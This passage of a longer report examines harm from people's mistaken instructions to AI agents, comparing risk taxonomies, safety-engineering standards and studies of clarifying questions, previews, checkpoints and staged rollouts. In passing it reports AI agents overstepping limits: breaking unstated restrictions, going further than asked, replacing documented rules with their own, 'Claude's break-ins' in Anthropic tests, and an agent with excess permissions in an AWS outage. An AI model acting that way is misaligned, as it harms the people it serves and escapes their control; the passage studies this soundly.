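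"Delete and recreate the environment" sounds reckless to someone who already knows about the 13-hour interruption, and successful rebuilds don't make the news. Giving most weight to what people and machines wrote before they knew the result partly protects against this hindsight bias. McDonald sent his objection before most of the cancellation letters went out, and Mythos 5 described the harm of publishing its package long before it did so, so both warnings came in time to act on. No comparable record of what the engineers or Kiro knew has come out of Amazon, so we can be much less confident about who should have known better in that case.

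## Where does this harm belong in a taxonomy of AI risk?

A taxonomy of risk sorts harms into kinds so that people can count them and choose remedies. A company that classifies a harm as misuse will look for bad users, and one that classifies it as misalignment will probably retrain its model. Neither step would have stopped the shopkeeper who, meaning no harm, told an AI system to check prices every second and slowed down a data service for its other customers. Published taxonomies of AI risk classify such an instruction very differently, and most have no category that fits it well.

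### What the AI knew

Google DeepMind's scheme, by Shah and colleagues, has four areas.

| Area | What happens |
|---|---|
| Misuse | The user deliberately uses the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm through a short series of outputs, without knowing that it will |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems cause harm together, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it |

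The taxonomy has no area for the person's own error. Its definition of a mistake mentions users only to require that they did not ask for or intend the harmful consequences, which separates mistakes from misuse. Whether a well-meaning user is careful, careless or badly misinformed doesn't change the label, which depends on what the AI knew.

Shah and colleagues define this knowledge broadly. An output has an "intrinsic reason" if something in the AI system or its training explains it, even if the AI could not put that reason into words. An "extrinsic reason" comes from the AI's surroundings. If a user is at a funeral but nobody has told the AI, and it jokes about death, the harm has an extrinsic reason and counts as a mistake.

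A current language model almost certainly has the information that 3.6 million queries an hour can overload a data service. If its developer would not endorse the model ignoring this information, the harm from the shopkeeper's order counts as misalignment. If the data service had wrongly advertised unlimited capacity, the model would have had no way to get the correct information, and the harm would count as a mistake, even though the shopkeeper's false belief about rivals' prices is the same in both cases. If the agent runs for months, the harm is not strictly a mistake, because the agent's outputs no longer form a short series. The harm is not structural either, because the shopkeeper could end it by changing one word of the order.

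The scheme also classifies some human errors as misalignment. Shah and colleagues count a wrong reward function as an intrinsic reason, because it is part of the training. Suppose designers set the penalty for crashing far too low, as in the published reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined. A resulting crash would count as misalignment, even though the car learned what its designers specified.

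The case of the traveller who insisted on a thirty-hour layover shows a gap in the taxonomy. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that the traveller will not sleep and will fall ill, warns them, and books the ticket when they insist. The traveller does not intend the harm, so it isn't misuse. The agent knew what would happen, so it isn't a mistake. The developer wants the agent to respect people's decisions about their own lives, so it isn't misalignment. And one person could have prevented it, so it isn't structural.

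Shah and colleagues allow for such cases, writing that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They group risks by the kind of mitigation each needs. They consider only harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, which excludes a ruined trip, and they set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe harm from them. But the gap remains for larger harms, for example if a finance minister insists on a policy after an AI has correctly warned that it will start a bank run.

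### Who caused it, and whether they meant to

The person's error is easier to place in a causal scheme from MIT. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier taxonomies and coded each by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Under this scheme, a sincere but mistaken order is a human-caused, unintentional, post-deployment risk.

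Of the collected risks, 39% have a human cause and 41% an AI cause, while 34% are intentional and 35% unintentional. The rest are ambiguous or have some other cause. From these figures alone, the share that is both human and unintentional could be anything from zero to 35%. Multiplying 39% by 35% to get about 14% would be wrong because intent is clearly related to who caused the risk. Fraud and cyberattacks, for example, are usually both human and intentional. The collection has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, so the shares may have shifted.

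We would learn little about principal error even from an exact figure. Slattery and colleagues coded risks as their sources presented them, so the shares reflect how often people write about each kind of risk rather than how often it occurs. The risks labeled human and unintentional, like the incidents with those labels, also include errors by people who were not directing an AI, such as a regulator who reacts too slowly.

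The repository also sorts risks by subject. The closest heading is "overreliance and unsafe use", which holds 4% of the risks and covers people who trust or depend on AI systems too much. But this harm doesn't require too much trust, since the shopkeeper could distrust AI completely and still order a refresh every second.

### Harm from systems that work

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six mechanisms by which the use of AI has led to harm. Hoffmann, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), derived them from more than 200 real cases in the AI Incident Database. Three of the mechanisms are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm".

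Integration harm comes closest to a faithfully executed mistake. It occurs when an AI system works as intended and nobody intends harm, but the system does not suit the setting. Hoffmann's example is the scheduling software that Starbucks used to match staff numbers to expected customers. It saved the company money but left workers with shifts that changed constantly, often at short notice. The software seems to have done what the company wanted, but the company had not considered what its staff needed.

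Hoffmann suggests an impact assessment before an organisation adopts a system. That makes sense for Starbucks, where the problem was the decision to use the software at all. But the shopkeeper's agent may suit the shop and run without trouble for a year before the shopkeeper gives it a bad order on a busy day. An assessment at the time of purchase would not have covered that order.

Failures of human oversight are different because they start with a wrong output. In one of Hoffmann's cases, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test for immigrants to Britain as possible cheating. Two reviewers had to agree before a result became invalid, but they showed automation bias and still invalidated more than half. The British government then cancelled visas based on those results.

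Hoffmann coded a random sample of 200 incidents to check the six mechanisms. AI failures played a part in 89 of them. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the counts overlap. Hoffmann warns that the database depends on journalists and probably underrepresents unspectacular harms such as integration harm.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) divides the risks from its models into three groups: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The first group covers more than misalignment in the usual sense. It also includes misunderstanding the task, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, called the scheme reasonable but thought this group was so broad that it could use subcategories.

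OpenAI's label "harmful instructions" fits a principal error like the shopkeeper's, but the remedy attached to it does not. OpenAI says a model can cause harm by simply following an instruction, which can happen even when the user means well. But its examples are instructions for self-harm and help with a violent act, and it recommends that models refuse certain categories of request or answer them in a safer form. An order to check prices too often belongs to none of those categories. OpenAI's advice to ask clarifying questions might help, but it comes under misaligned goals.

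### What safety engineers call it

Engineers have classified this kind of harm for much longer than AI researchers have. Suppose a nurse means to set a drug pump to 5.0 millilitres an hour but types 50, and the pump delivers 50 as instructed. IEC 62366, the international standard on the usability of medical devices, calls this a "use error", an action or omission by the user that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The category excludes malfunctions of the pump. It also excludes "abnormal use", which is a deliberate violation of normal use, such as sabotage, that the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control through the user interface.

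The nurse's slip corresponds to an error in the instruction. The standard is less useful when the error occurs before the instruction is given. If a doctor misdiagnoses a patient and prescribes 50, and the nurse enters 50 correctly, the error is in clinical judgment, which the standard doesn't cover. Many of the worst principal errors are of this kind, because the principal gives exactly the instruction they intended and the mistake is in the judgment behind it.

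The car industry has one standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and another, ISO 21448, for hazards that remain when every part meets its specification. For example, an automatic brake may work as specified and still stop the car for a harmless metal plate in the road, because its designers never considered metal plates. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, which includes a driver sincerely trusting the system too much. In most writing on AI risk, "misuse" has almost the opposite meaning, because it implies bad intent.

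Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a more general account in *Engineering a Safer World*. In her theory, the controller of a process, whether a person or a machine, relies on a model of that process. Accidents often happen because the model is wrong and the controller gives a command that would have been safe if the model were right. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still high above the ground.

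Leveson applies the same idea to people. The shopkeeper's "process model" contains rivals who change their prices every second, and the order makes sense given that model. Leveson also distinguishes several ways a command can be unsafe, and the shopkeeper's order fits two of them, because it should never have been given and it went on for too long. Shah and colleagues cite her book as an example of the safety engineering that should limit AI mistakes, but they don't use her analysis in their four areas.

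The EU's AI Act has a legal version of this idea, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse, whether or not the user means harm. Most principal errors fall outside this definition because the person is using the system for its intended purpose, as when someone tells a booking agent to find the cheapest flight. Providers of high-risk systems must also assess the risks of intended use, which may cover some mistaken orders, but an ordinary booking or shopping agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

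### Three ways to make room for it

A taxonomy of AI risk could add principal error as a category next to misuse and misalignment. It could instead keep its existing categories and have coders record, as a separate factor, whether a principal error contributed to each incident. Or it could sort incidents by where an error entered the chain from beliefs to review. The table shows how each design would handle two cases.

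| Design | The shopkeeper's order | Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate category | Principal error | Principal error or misalignment, and the coder has to choose |
| Added factor | Misalignment or AI mistake, with principal error contributing | Misalignment, with principal error contributing |
| Link in the chain | Belief (about rivals' prices) | Belief (Anthropic's, about the internet connection) and execution (the models') |

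A separate category for harm caused by human error in directing AI systems would make the problem visible and let anyone count the cases. Such a category works best when the person's error is the only one. In the Claude incidents, the harm happened only because both Anthropic and its models made errors, so having to choose one category would hide one of the two causes.

Coders would also find it hard to agree. Suppose two people independently read 100 incidents, each labels 10 of them as principal errors, and they have 5 of those in common. They give the same answer on 90 incidents, the 5 shared ones and the 85 that neither labelled. That sounds good, but two coders who each picked 10 incidents at random would give the same answer on about 82. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

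κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. When a category is rare, coders can have a high rate of agreement without agreeing much about which incidents belong in it.

A separate category for this harm is least helpful for choosing remedies, because it would give a typing slip, a false belief and a careless approval the same label. An agent that repeats an order back to the person who wrote it might catch the slip but wouldn't correct the belief.

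A taxonomy can treat users' mistaken instructions as a factor that contributes to risks, which avoids having to assign the resulting harm to a single category. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which reviewed 86 academic documents, already separates 13 kinds of large-scale risk from 50 sources that contribute to them, including automation bias and the speed at which AI systems operate. The same source can contribute to several kinds of risk, so automation bias does not have to be classified as either an economic problem or a security problem. Users' mistaken instructions are not among the 50 sources, but they could be added within the same structure.

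A factor may apply too widely to be useful. Somebody approved, bought, configured or failed to test the AI in nearly every incident, so a coder who asks only whether a human error contributed will almost always answer yes. Coders would then agree closely on the label, but it would not help distinguish one incident from another. The factor needs a stricter test, such as requiring the coder to name a specific error whose correction would have prevented most of the harm.

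A factor also has to be attached to a main category. The warned traveller's case fits none of Google DeepMind's four areas, so a coder using that scheme would have nothing to attach the factor to. The main list would need an entry for cases where the AI did nothing wrong.

Sorting by link works best for choosing remedies, because each link calls for a different one. It also allows for several errors in one incident. But beliefs and goals are much harder to observe than the wording of an instruction, which anyone can check in a log. Coders who see only the shopkeeper's order for constant refreshes would have to guess whether it came from a false belief about rivals or whether the shopkeeper had come to want fresh prices for their own sake.

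Exact agreement also becomes less likely as coders judge more links. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each of five links, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all five for only about 59% of incidents (0.9⁵). It would be fairer to report agreement for each link separately, and to let coders write "belief or goal" when they cannot tell which applies.

This design also has gaps. A thief who uses an agent competently makes no error at any link. If a thousand shopkeepers each order a reasonable hourly refresh, together they may overload the data service even though none of them made a mistake. A taxonomy still needs categories for misuse and structural risk to cover such cases.

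The factor seems to be the best choice, with the link as its value. Coders would keep the familiar categories for the AI's part and for malicious users, add an entry for an AI that did nothing wrong, and record each link where the principal went wrong. This takes more work than assigning a single label. The expected agreement among coders is also only a prediction. Several people could test it by coding the same few dozen incidents without seeing each other's answers.

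### A short decision procedure

Four questions are enough to apply this design. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer to any of them, and an incident with several harms may need separate answers for each harm.

1. Did the person who gave the order mean to do harm? If so, record misuse.
2. Would a competent and well-meaning agent with the same instruction and information have acted differently? If so, record misalignment if the AI knowingly went against what its developer or principal intended, and an AI mistake if it did not.
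3. If the person meant no harm, is there a particular belief, goal, instruction or approval that they would have changed with better information or reasoning, and would the change have prevented most of the harm? If so, record principal error and every link where it occurred.
4. If the first three answers are all no, was it bad luck, a dispute about values, or the combined effect of many reasonable orders?

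The third question separates the person's error from the AI's, so a coder can record either or both. The table shows the procedure applied to the flight booking, the cancelled humanities grants and the interruption at AWS.

| Case | Did the person mean harm? | The AI's part | The principal's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight: the traveller had said they can't sleep in airports | No | AI mistake | None |
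| Flight: the traveller did not mention a bad back | No | None | Instruction |
| Flight: the traveller heard about the layover and insisted | No | None | Belief, and an approval based on it |
| Grants that a better definition of DEI might have saved | Disputed | Unclear | Instruction |
| The other cancelled grants | Disputed | None that mattered | None, or a belief about the law |
| AWS interruption | No | Unknown | Probably belief |

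The flight example is easy to classify because it gives a coder all the necessary information, including what the traveller was thinking. It also shows why a single label isn't enough. The cases of the bad back and the thirty-hour layover both involve principal errors, but a question about the traveller's needs would have prevented the problem only in the first.

The grants need two rows because the careless instruction mattered only for the roughly 90 grants that a proper definition of DEI might have saved. A false belief about the law would count as a principal error behind every cancellation if correcting it would have stopped the officials, but there is no good evidence that it would have.

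Coders would also disagree about whether the officials meant harm. The officials meant to end the grants and presumably thought this was good for the country. A coder who agrees with the judge that they violated the recipients' free speech may see an intention to harm, while one who shares the officials' view of the spending may see no harm at all. The procedure can't settle this disagreement, but it can at least show that the coders disagree about harm and not about the quality of the prompt.

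Most of the classification for the AWS case is left blank because Amazon has published so little about it. Amazon did say that the agent had broader permissions than expected, which suggests that someone held a false belief about what it could do.

The procedure works badly for the landlords who used the rent-setting program. Its first question counts a landlord who guessed that the program fixed prices as misusing it, but not one who sincerely trusted it, though both gave the same order. It has no good answer for a landlord who avoided asking whether the program fixed prices. All of them also have a reason to claim afterwards that they knew nothing.

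Hoffmann faces the same difficulty and describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle. When the evidence is unclear, Hoffmann assumes the harm was unintentional. This rule would classify nearly all the landlords under principal error and make misuse look rarer than it is. The taxonomy could add a third answer to the first question for people who deliberately avoided finding out, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Coders would still need emails or testimony to recognise it, and most incident reports contain neither.

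### Would this let developers blame users?

Companies have a reason to welcome a category for other people's mistakes. Amazon called the Kiro incident "user error" the day after the story appeared. If an official taxonomy had a similar-sounding heading, every developer could cite it, and the people with the least control over a system might be blamed for its failures, as Elish warned.

The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) would also have grounds to object to moving responsibility towards users. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that this mismatch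 already weakens the incentive to reduce the risks, because those who could reduce them are not the ones who suffer from them. Moving responsibility towards users would weaken that incentive further.

But a person whose error causes harm isn't necessarily responsible for it. Medical engineers say "use error" instead of "user error" because the fault often lies in a confusing device. Under IEC 62366, a manufacturer has to look for use errors that could cause harm, design the device to prevent them, and test it with real users. Only abnormal use falls outside this duty, and only after the manufacturer has done what it reasonably can with the interface. A category for principal error could likewise give AI developers more duties.

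Leaving out a category for this harm protects users from blame less than it seems to. Amazon blamed an employee without relying on a taxonomy. If a company can choose only between "misuse" and "AI failure", it may well choose misuse, which accuses a well-meaning person of something worse than a mistake.

Besides ordinary users, principals include Anthropic in its own tests, the experts who design reward functions, and the officials who wrote the prompt about DEI. "User error" would be a poor name for this category of harm because it would leave out these other principals.

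The comparison with medical devices has limits. Regulators expect the makers of drug pumps to deal with use errors, but no comparable regime covers most AI agents. A drug pump also does only a few things, so its maker can list the likely use errors. A general-purpose agent may receive almost any order, so its developer can always argue that nobody could have foreseen the one that caused harm. The objection is therefore still partly valid wherever companies write and code their own incident reports.

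Two rules would reduce the danger. Someone other than the company involved should assign the code, and the record should have a separate entry for who could have prevented the harm. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. In the shopkeeper's case, only the shopkeeper held the false belief, but the agent's developer and the data service could each have limited the number of queries without knowing what the shopkeeper believed.

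## What reduces the harm, and how well does it work?

Some measures correct the principal's mistake, and others limit the damage whatever the mistake was. For example, an agent can ask a question to fill a gap in an instruction, while a cap on queries would have protected the data service without changing the shopkeeper's mind. Questions are the measure researchers have tested most thoroughly, and they work best when the principal knows the missing facts and only forgot to mention them.

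### Questions about a vague instruction

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could ask unlimited questions of a simulated client who knew the full requirements. It then had to write the software without further help. Li and colleagues also tested two models without allowing questions, and again with the full requirements supplied at the start. The table shows the share of tasks in which the software passed every test.

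| Model | No questions | Questions to the client | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed more than half of the gap, but under favourable conditions. The agents were told to ask about critical details. The client was an AI, so fatigue didn't limit its answers, and a second AI checked its replies.

Agents ask much less often when they decide for themselves whether to ask. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) left out parts of 48 tasks or made those parts vague, then ran five models on four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents asked a question in about 10% of these runs on three of the harnesses and in 27% on the fourth. When an instruction left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the restriction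 in every task they finished.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much asking would have helped. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the same system's average result under complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a restriction was missing. An agent can tell that it has no goal, but it has little reason to ask about a restriction nobody mentioned. Principals should therefore state restrictions even if they expect the agent to ask about everything else.

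Finding one gap is often not enough. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and an agent had to resolve all of them to pass. With complete information, four models passed between 67% and 91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they passed between 1% and 39%. The best result came from Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks, where it resolved 61% of the gaps. If it had found each gap independently, it would have found all four gaps in a typical task in

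0.61⁴ = 14%

of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% it achieved. Newer models may do better, but a small chance of missing each gap will still add up in a long instruction.

The timing of questions matters too. When the same model had to ask its questions from the task description alone, without looking at the database, it resolved only 11% of the gaps. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss the gaps it could only have noticed while working.

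Every question costs the principal time, so Trinh and colleagues score agents on both the share of gaps they resolve (R) and the share of their questions that are relevant (P):

score = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps (R = 80%) but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant (P = 8%), scores 14.5%. Training can improve this balance. When Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on a version of their score, it asked better questions and passed more tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and, in 84% of cases, correctly judged whether to ask.

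An AI can also interview the principal or draft the instruction. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the instructions Claude drafted did about as well as the choices they summarised, but Claude needed those choices to write them. In Anthropic's office market, the interviews were short, and one of the resulting agents still bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

### When the principal does not know the answer

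*Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that a question is useful only if it affects the result and the user can answer it. Someone with a false belief will answer confidently and wrongly. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find the truth from other sources. In its main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries each payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so retrying would charge customers twice.

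Liu and colleagues built 64 such tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's code and records or by running experiments. Eight leading models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks when the instruction spelled them out. When the instruction gave only the owner's partial and sometimes mistaken understanding, they did so in 3% to 28% of tasks on the first attempt. After each failure, a simulated owner saw a consequence that would have affected customers in a real shop, such as a double charge, and gave a new instruction. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 11% to 30% over four attempts, still far below the 64% it achieved with complete instructions.

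Agents met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt when they were told to treat the owner's words as evidence and inspect the project themselves, rather than to treat those words as the complete specification. Making the agent write a plan first did not help any of the three models tested that way complete more tasks, often because the agent stopped investigating too early.

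Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs. In 10, the agent acted on the owner's false belief even though the records contradicted it. In another 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. Giving an agent more freedom to interpret orders therefore leads to new errors and raises the question of when it may override a person. An agent can avoid that question by reporting what it found before acting on it. The shopkeeper's agent, for instance, could log rivals' prices for a day and show how rarely they changed.

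### Previews that people can check

A preview shows the principal what an order will do, but people may accept it as uncritically as any other output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what-if questions about changing a key step, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without adding mental effort, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

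The assumptions in that experiment were the AI's. Asking principals about their own assumptions might help with false beliefs, but that would need a separate test.

A preview also has to be easier to check than the work itself. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. The shopkeeper would learn little from a preview of the code that refreshes a thousand prices every second. A line reading "3.6 million queries an hour to one supplier" would take a moment to read and might lead the shopkeeper to reconsider.

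### Fewer approvals, at better moments

Approving every step is tedious, and checking only at the end can waste a lot of work. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised AI agents and repaired their mistakes, sometimes with checks along the way and sometimes with one check at the end. Checking along the way cut the time per task by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

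A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose a task has n steps of s seconds each, every step has a small probability p of going wrong, and a check takes c seconds. If the person checks every k steps, an error spoils about half of the steps since the last check, so

extra time ≈ (n/k) × c + n × p × (k/2) × s

The expected added time is lowest when a person checks every k = √(2c / ps) steps, where c is the time per check, p is the error rate per step and s is the time per step. For 40 steps of 20 seconds, a 1% error rate and 10-second checks, the best interval is 10 steps, which adds about 80 seconds. A single check at the end adds about 170 seconds, and checking every step adds about 400.

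The formula assumes that the person recognises every error and can redo the work. It does not apply to an irreversible step, which needs a check just before it is taken. It also does not help with the person's own mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues tested only mistakes made by the agent. It is also unclear how many agents one person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues say developers need to establish this limit before relying on human oversight.

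Agents are poor at recognizing for themselves when an action is dangerous. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting an old copy of some code, in 2,208 wordings. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when the damage would stay contained (65.5%).

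Ji and colleagues therefore recommend that the surrounding software require approval for irreversible or far-reaching actions, regardless of the agent's own assessment. They did not test this, since all their agents ran without approvals, and most of their models were small ones that newer models outperform. They did find that precise wording helps, with 68% of the agents' actions being safe when the instruction named its target exactly, compared with 9% when it was most vague.

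Automated checks are not subject to fatigue, but one based on what the user wants, like Anthropic's classifier, may allow an action that the user wants only because of a mistaken belief. A fixed limit on spending or queries applies whatever the user believes. However, it sometimes blocks a sound order, so somebody has to be available to lift the limit.

### Small batches, undo and a second person

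An agent can also carry out an order in stages. In the refund example, a $10 error in one judgment added up to $100,000 over 10,000 parcels. If the agent had paid 100 refunds and then waited for someone to check the results, the error would have added up to only $1,000 by then.

The evidence for staging comes mostly from ordinary software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers before the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. CrowdStrike then began to release such updates in stages. If the first stage had reached 1% of those machines and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

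Staging slows down every order, including the sound ones, and catches only errors that become visible between stages. A crash is obvious within minutes, but customers may take months to leave after a badly judged price rise. Similarly, an undo function helps only if somebody discovers the mistake while it can still be reversed.

When the stakes are high, organisations often require a second person to check a decision. Hospitals have long used this rule, with mixed results. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine to children. When double-checking was mandatory, the study found no significant link between it and fewer errors. The second nurse nearly always knew the first nurse's answer, so the checks were rarely independent. Nurses who double-checked voluntarily made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful in general.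 A second approver of an AI agent's work should probably see the goal and the proposed action before hearing the first approver's opinion.

### Can people learn to judge better?

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) surveys remedies for biases that could affect decisions about AI. Knowing about a bias does not always prevent it. People who have been warned about anchoring, for example, still make estimates that are too close to the first number they hear. Listing reasons why that number is irrelevant does help. The remedy for hindsight bias is to write down predictions and the reasons for them before the outcome is known. Someone who directs an AI agent can note what result they expect before giving the order.

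Talking to other people can help too. In one puzzle, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, and many judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In one experiment in the survey, 58% made this error. The share fell to 33% when a correct answer earned a small payment, and to 17% when people could consult two others. A group that shares a false belief about the facts would not benefit in this way.

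Some training has lasting effects. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that a single session with a computer game reduced scores on tests of several biases by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two to three months later. An instructional video had a smaller effect, about 19%, which also lasted. In a later study of 290 graduate students, those who had already had such training were less likely to choose a biased solution to a business case that didn't mention bias. Neither study involved directing an AI.

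Training can also change how much people rely on AI. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes training in which people learned by watching others. This reduced their biases and made them take more advice, but taking more advice helps only when the advice is good.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people must think before accepting its answer, for example by committing to their own view first. *AI Watchdog* reports that this reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three versions of cognitive forcing failed in a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, warns that forcing can even make automation bias worse. It also mentions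 doctors who see so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them.

Ghosh and colleagues report that the forcing designs that worked best in earlier research were often the ones users found most frustrating. A company that chooses its safeguards by customer satisfaction may therefore remove the effective ones.

Committing to a view before seeing an AI's answer mainly protects people from copying a wrong answer. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered before they saw the biased program's answer, and they still absorbed its bias over time. Committing first also doesn't correct a false belief the person already held.

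### Help from an AI with facts and forecasts

An AI can challenge such a belief directly. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed. It argued against the theory using facts that addressed each person's reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. The researchers measured what people said they believed. Most principals are also less attached to a business assumption than these people were to a conspiracy theory. The result suggests that an agent's objection can change a principal's mind if it addresses the principal's reasons.

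AI has also improved people's forecasts. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people an AI assistant for predicting real events, such as the value of a stock index on a future date. Those with a stronger model were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no forecasts. Accuracy improved even when the researchers instructed the stronger model to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. One unusual question strongly influenced the results.

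The AI may share the person's error or just agree with them, as some chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments did. Someone who wants a real second opinion should ask for the evidence against a plan, ideally without revealing which side they favor.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

People can also choose how much of the work to hand over. *Choose Your Agent* compared three kinds of AI help in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players could not see what it was worth to the others. The 243 participants played one game with each kind of AI, all built on the same model, and could decide at every turn whether to use it.

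| Kind of help | What the AI did | Group's gain, as a share of the maximum | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommended a move | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | Commented on the player's own plan | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | Made the move itself | 62.1% | 19% |
| No AI | Nothing | 53.7% | 21% |

The figure for groups without AI comes from an earlier experiment with the same game. Only the delegate clearly improved on that figure, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10). About half of the estimated gain went to players who had not used the delegate to make offers, because other players' delegates offered them better trades.

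The AI coach saw players' plans before they acted, so it could have corrected their reasoning. But players kept their original offer about 70% of the time, even when the coach recommended something else. Nobody had told them that the coach was better at the game than most people, so ignoring its advice was not unreasonable.

The delegate did well in a game whose rules told players what each chip was worth to them, so they could not be wrong about their goals. Outside the laboratory, a delegate that trades skillfully for a mistaken goal would do more damage than an adviser whose suggestions the principal often ignores. Participants also could not veto or change the delegate's moves, so delegating meant giving up the chance to catch a mistake partway through.

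Participants' preferences were a poor guide to their results here, as they were for the what-if questions about AI plans. This is a reason to be cautious about measures that researchers have tested only by asking people what they want, such as the confirmations before sending an email that students requested in Pochampally and colleagues' study. Each participant played only one game with each kind of help, so the experiment didn't test whether people would learn to delegate more wisely with practice.

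## Would human limits still cause harm if AI reliably did what people want?

In two posts in December 2018, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that even "aligned" AI, which reliably tries to do what its users want, could lead to disaster because of what Dai called human safety problems. According to Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, these are the human counterparts of known problems with AI. For example, a cleaning robot trained in a factory may behave dangerously in an office because nothing in its training resembled one. People may also judge badly in situations unlike any they have learned from. Dai was questioning an assumption behind many remedies for principal error, that people judge well once they have the facts and time to think.

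### The argument step by step

Dai's argument has four premises.

1. People formed their sense of what is good in a narrow range of situations.
2. Outside that range, their judgment is often unreliable.
3. Powerful AI will create many new situations faster than people can learn to deal with them.
4. An aligned AI will act on the judgments people make in those situations, and may also change what they value.

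If all four hold, people may sincerely ask for things, and be pleased to get them, that they would have rejected with more understanding.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since nobody has had to decide what to do with the powers that advanced AI might bring. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the more radical idea that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that make them untrustworthy. If so, those values could mislead people in familiar situations too.

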